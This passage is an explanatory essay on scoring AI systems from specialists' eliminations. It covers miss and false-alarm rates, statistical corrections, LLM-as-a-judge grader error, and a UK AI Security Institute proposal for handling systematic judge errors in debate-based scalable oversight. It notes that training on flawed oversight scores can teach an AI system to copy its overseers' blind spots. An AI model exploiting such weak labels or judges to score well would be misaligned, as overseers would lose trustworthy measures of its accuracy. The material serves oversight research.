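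Training could make this worse if one specialist attributes far more cases to her own specialty than the others do to theirs. For example, a cardiologist who says the heart is the problem in a fifth of her colleagues' patients will rule out the heart less often than they rule out their own organs, and will sometimes endorse a heart diagnosis that is wrong. An AI system that can't work out what is wrong with a patient would then do best by diagnosing a heart problem.

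The same case can also produce both a miss and a false alarm. When a heart attack looks like indigestion, the cardiologist may say "no" and a gut specialist may say "yes". If this happens with all 400 atypical patients in the four-field example, about 100 see the specialist who wrongly rejects them, about 100 see the one who wrongly claims them, and about 200 see one of the other two, who correctly say "no".

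An AI system that always answers correctly now scores 90%, both on the eliminations and on the "yes" labels. One that always mistakes the lookalike disease for the correct diagnosis scores 100% on both, although its true accuracy is 90%. Training on the score would teach the more accurate system to make the specialists' mistake.

### Checks that need no known answers

Organisers can look for misses by counting how often specialists say "yes". With K fields and no errors, 1/K of the answers should be "yes". A 10% miss rate lowers this from 25% to 22.5% with four fields, and from 6.25% to 5.6% with 16. Differences this small are hard to distinguish from chance. The gap would reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking it seriously, after about 1,200 questions with four fields and 6,000 with 16.

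Comparing the two accuracy estimates is more sensitive. Misses lower the estimate from eliminations but not the one from "yes" labels, so an AI system that is right 90% of the time would get 81.6% from eliminations and 90% from "yes" labels. With four fields, that gap would reach two standard errors after about 600 questions. As the earlier table shows, the gap appears even if all the misses are atypical cases, but it doesn't show which AI system handles those cases better.

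False alarms can keep both checks from detecting misses. With 16 fields, a false alarm rate of 0.67% adds as many "yes" answers as a 10% miss rate removes. When the same case produces both errors, neither check detects a problem. In the lookalike disease example, exactly 25% of the answers are "yes", and each AI system's two estimates agree.

Sending a sample of questions to all K specialists gives more information. If specialists never raise false alarms, the questions that nobody claims are the ones somebody missed. If they do raise false alarms, the organisers also learn which questions two or more specialists claim. Suppose there are 16 fields, specialists again miss 10% of the questions in their own field and wrongly claim 5% of the others, and their errors are independent. If exactly one specialist claims a question, she has an 8% chance of being wrong, compared with 45% for a single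 "yes" from the random draw.

This takes 16 replies per question and still has gaps. At those error rates, more than half of the missed questions would have at least one false claimant and so wouldn't show up as unclaimed. The right answer to an unclaimed question may also be missing from the list, as with the network failures that turned out to be the customer's fault. Somebody then has to find the true answer, which may be impossible for the questions that most need this oversight. For a patient, waiting to see how the illness develops might reveal the answer.

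### Corrections that need a measured miss rate

If the organisers know *e*, they can solve the earlier equation for the true accuracy:

*A* = (estimate − *e*)/(1 − K*e*).

In the four-field example, this gives (0.816 − 0.032)/(1 − 0.129), or 90%. The denominator is zero when specialists never recognise a case from their own field, because their eliminations then contain no information.

Researchers use a similar correction when one language model grades another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the grader's error rates from a set of answers that people have also marked, and then applies a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the formula as

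true accuracy = (share graded correct + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1),

where sensitivity is the share of right answers that the grader accepts and specificity is the share of wrong answers that it rejects.

Organisers should measure the miss rate *m* and calculate *e* from it, because measuring *e* directly is very inefficient. With 16 fields and a 10% miss rate, checking 500 random eliminations would turn up only three or four wrong ones. An estimate of *e* one standard error too low or too high would put the corrected accuracy at 85% or 96%. Giving 500 cases with known answers to the right specialists would narrow that range to 89–91%.

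However, the correction works only if the specialists' misses are unrelated to the AI system's mistakes. If the specialists miss every atypical case, the corrected score in effect measures accuracy only on typical cases, so it is 100% both for the AI system that is always right and for the one that fails the atypical cases.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. A grader's quality, measured as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, is zero if it guesses. On biology questions, one grader scored 0.38 on the first model's answers but only 0.09 on the second's. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can reverse their order, and Fiedler found a case where it did so with apparent confidence. Oversight by elimination also applies one miss rate to every AI system, although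 the systems may differ in how many of the specialists' mistakes they share.

A hospital needs a lot of data to show that an AI system's mistakes are unrelated to its specialists' mistakes. Amoei and colleagues propose an audit that uses cases with known answers to count how often the hospital's doctors are wrong, how often an AI system is wrong, and how often both are wrong on the same case. In their invented example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the AI system in 7.5%, so both should be wrong in 0.71% if their errors are independent. The hospital accepts the AI system only if the data rule out a shared error rate more than 1.2 times that rate. Even if the errors are independent, the AI system would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

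A miss rate measured on everyday patients may also be too low for an AI test. Organisers are likely to choose hard questions, since AI systems already answer the easy ones. If 30% of the questions were atypical instead of 10%, the specialists in the earlier example would miss 30% of their cases, and an AI system that was always right would score 73%.

The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses the same difficulty in debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. It considers judges who are wrong on a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. A judge who is rarely wrong on natural questions could be wrong much more often on the unusual ones that skilled debaters steer towards. The post proposes letting one debater overrule a limited share of the judge's answers, so that the other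 can win only with an argument that doesn't depend on any small set of those answers.

A commenter on the post objected that nobody can measure the judge's error rate without knowing the right answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. The same method would be a reasonable way to check specialists' eliminations.

The post also points out that repeating a question can overcome random errors, but systematic errors require different questions. If a cardiologist keeps dismissing heart attacks in patients without chest pain, the organisers won't correct her by asking again whether the problem is the heart, but they might by asking whether anything in the record rules out a heart attack.

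### Atypical cases with known answers

The most direct remedy is to add atypical cases whose answers are already known, such as heart attacks that caused no chest pain but were later confirmed by a blood test. Organisers can use these to measure how often specialists miss atypical cases, separately from typical ones, and can also give them to the AI systems. Even 20 would easily distinguish the system that is always right from the one that fails every atypical case, without any specialist's help.

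Adding more own-field cases could also lower the specialists' thresholds, as extra targets helped people searching for rare objects. But any increase in false alarms would add up across 16 fields. The added cases also cover only the kinds of atypical presentation that someone eventually recognised, and the AI systems may have seen published cases during training.

### Allowing "unsure"

Letting specialists say "unsure" would remove some wrong eliminations, along with many correct ones. Faculty internists in the 2005 experiment doubted their answers 74% of the time when they were wrong and 46% of the time when they were right. If specialists did the same in the example with four fields and unrelated errors, wrong eliminations would fall from 100 to 26 and correct ones from 3,000 to 1,620. The AI system's estimated accuracy would rise from 81.6% to 85.9%, which would remove about half the bias,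 but almost half the labels would be lost.

Organisers can't just discard the "unsure" questions, because if AI systems also do worse on them, a score based on the rest will be too high. Sending these questions to all K specialists would avoid that problem and require fewer reviews than sending every question. But it would do little to help with atypical cases that look familiar.

### Training methods that tolerate errors

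Wang and colleagues used the online workers' photo labels to test five training methods designed to tolerate labeling errors. All five were 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate with the workers' labels than with computer-generated labels whose errors were random. For methods not designed to tolerate errors, the difference was at most about five points in either direction. The experiment's description leaves some doubt about whether the random errors were as common as the workers', but the similar results for the other methods suggest they were. People's errors therefore seem to have patterns that the five error-tolerant methods can't handle.

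Collecting exclusions from three workers per photo instead of one helped more, and most methods gained 7 to 13 points on the ten-class photos. But those workers chose among random class names, so a second worker often excluded a different class. A second cardiologist asked about the same atypical patient, though, may well repeat the first one's mistake.

Another option is to find and remove the wrong eliminations, but standard data-cleaning tools can make matters worse. Mai and colleagues found that some of them treat "not a truck" as if it meant "truck". These tools therefore rank a photo of a truck wrongly labeled "not a truck" among the most trustworthy data.

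Mai and colleagues' own program avoids this by flagging only eliminations that exclude its best guess. They also give a formula for the share of flagged eliminations that are mistakes. By that formula, if specialists had a 10% miss rate and such a program guessed right 80% of the time, only 29% of the eliminations it flagged would be mistakes, whatever the number of fields. For that share to reach 90%, the program would have to guess right about 99% of the time, and a program that accurate could mark the AI system's answers without any specialists.
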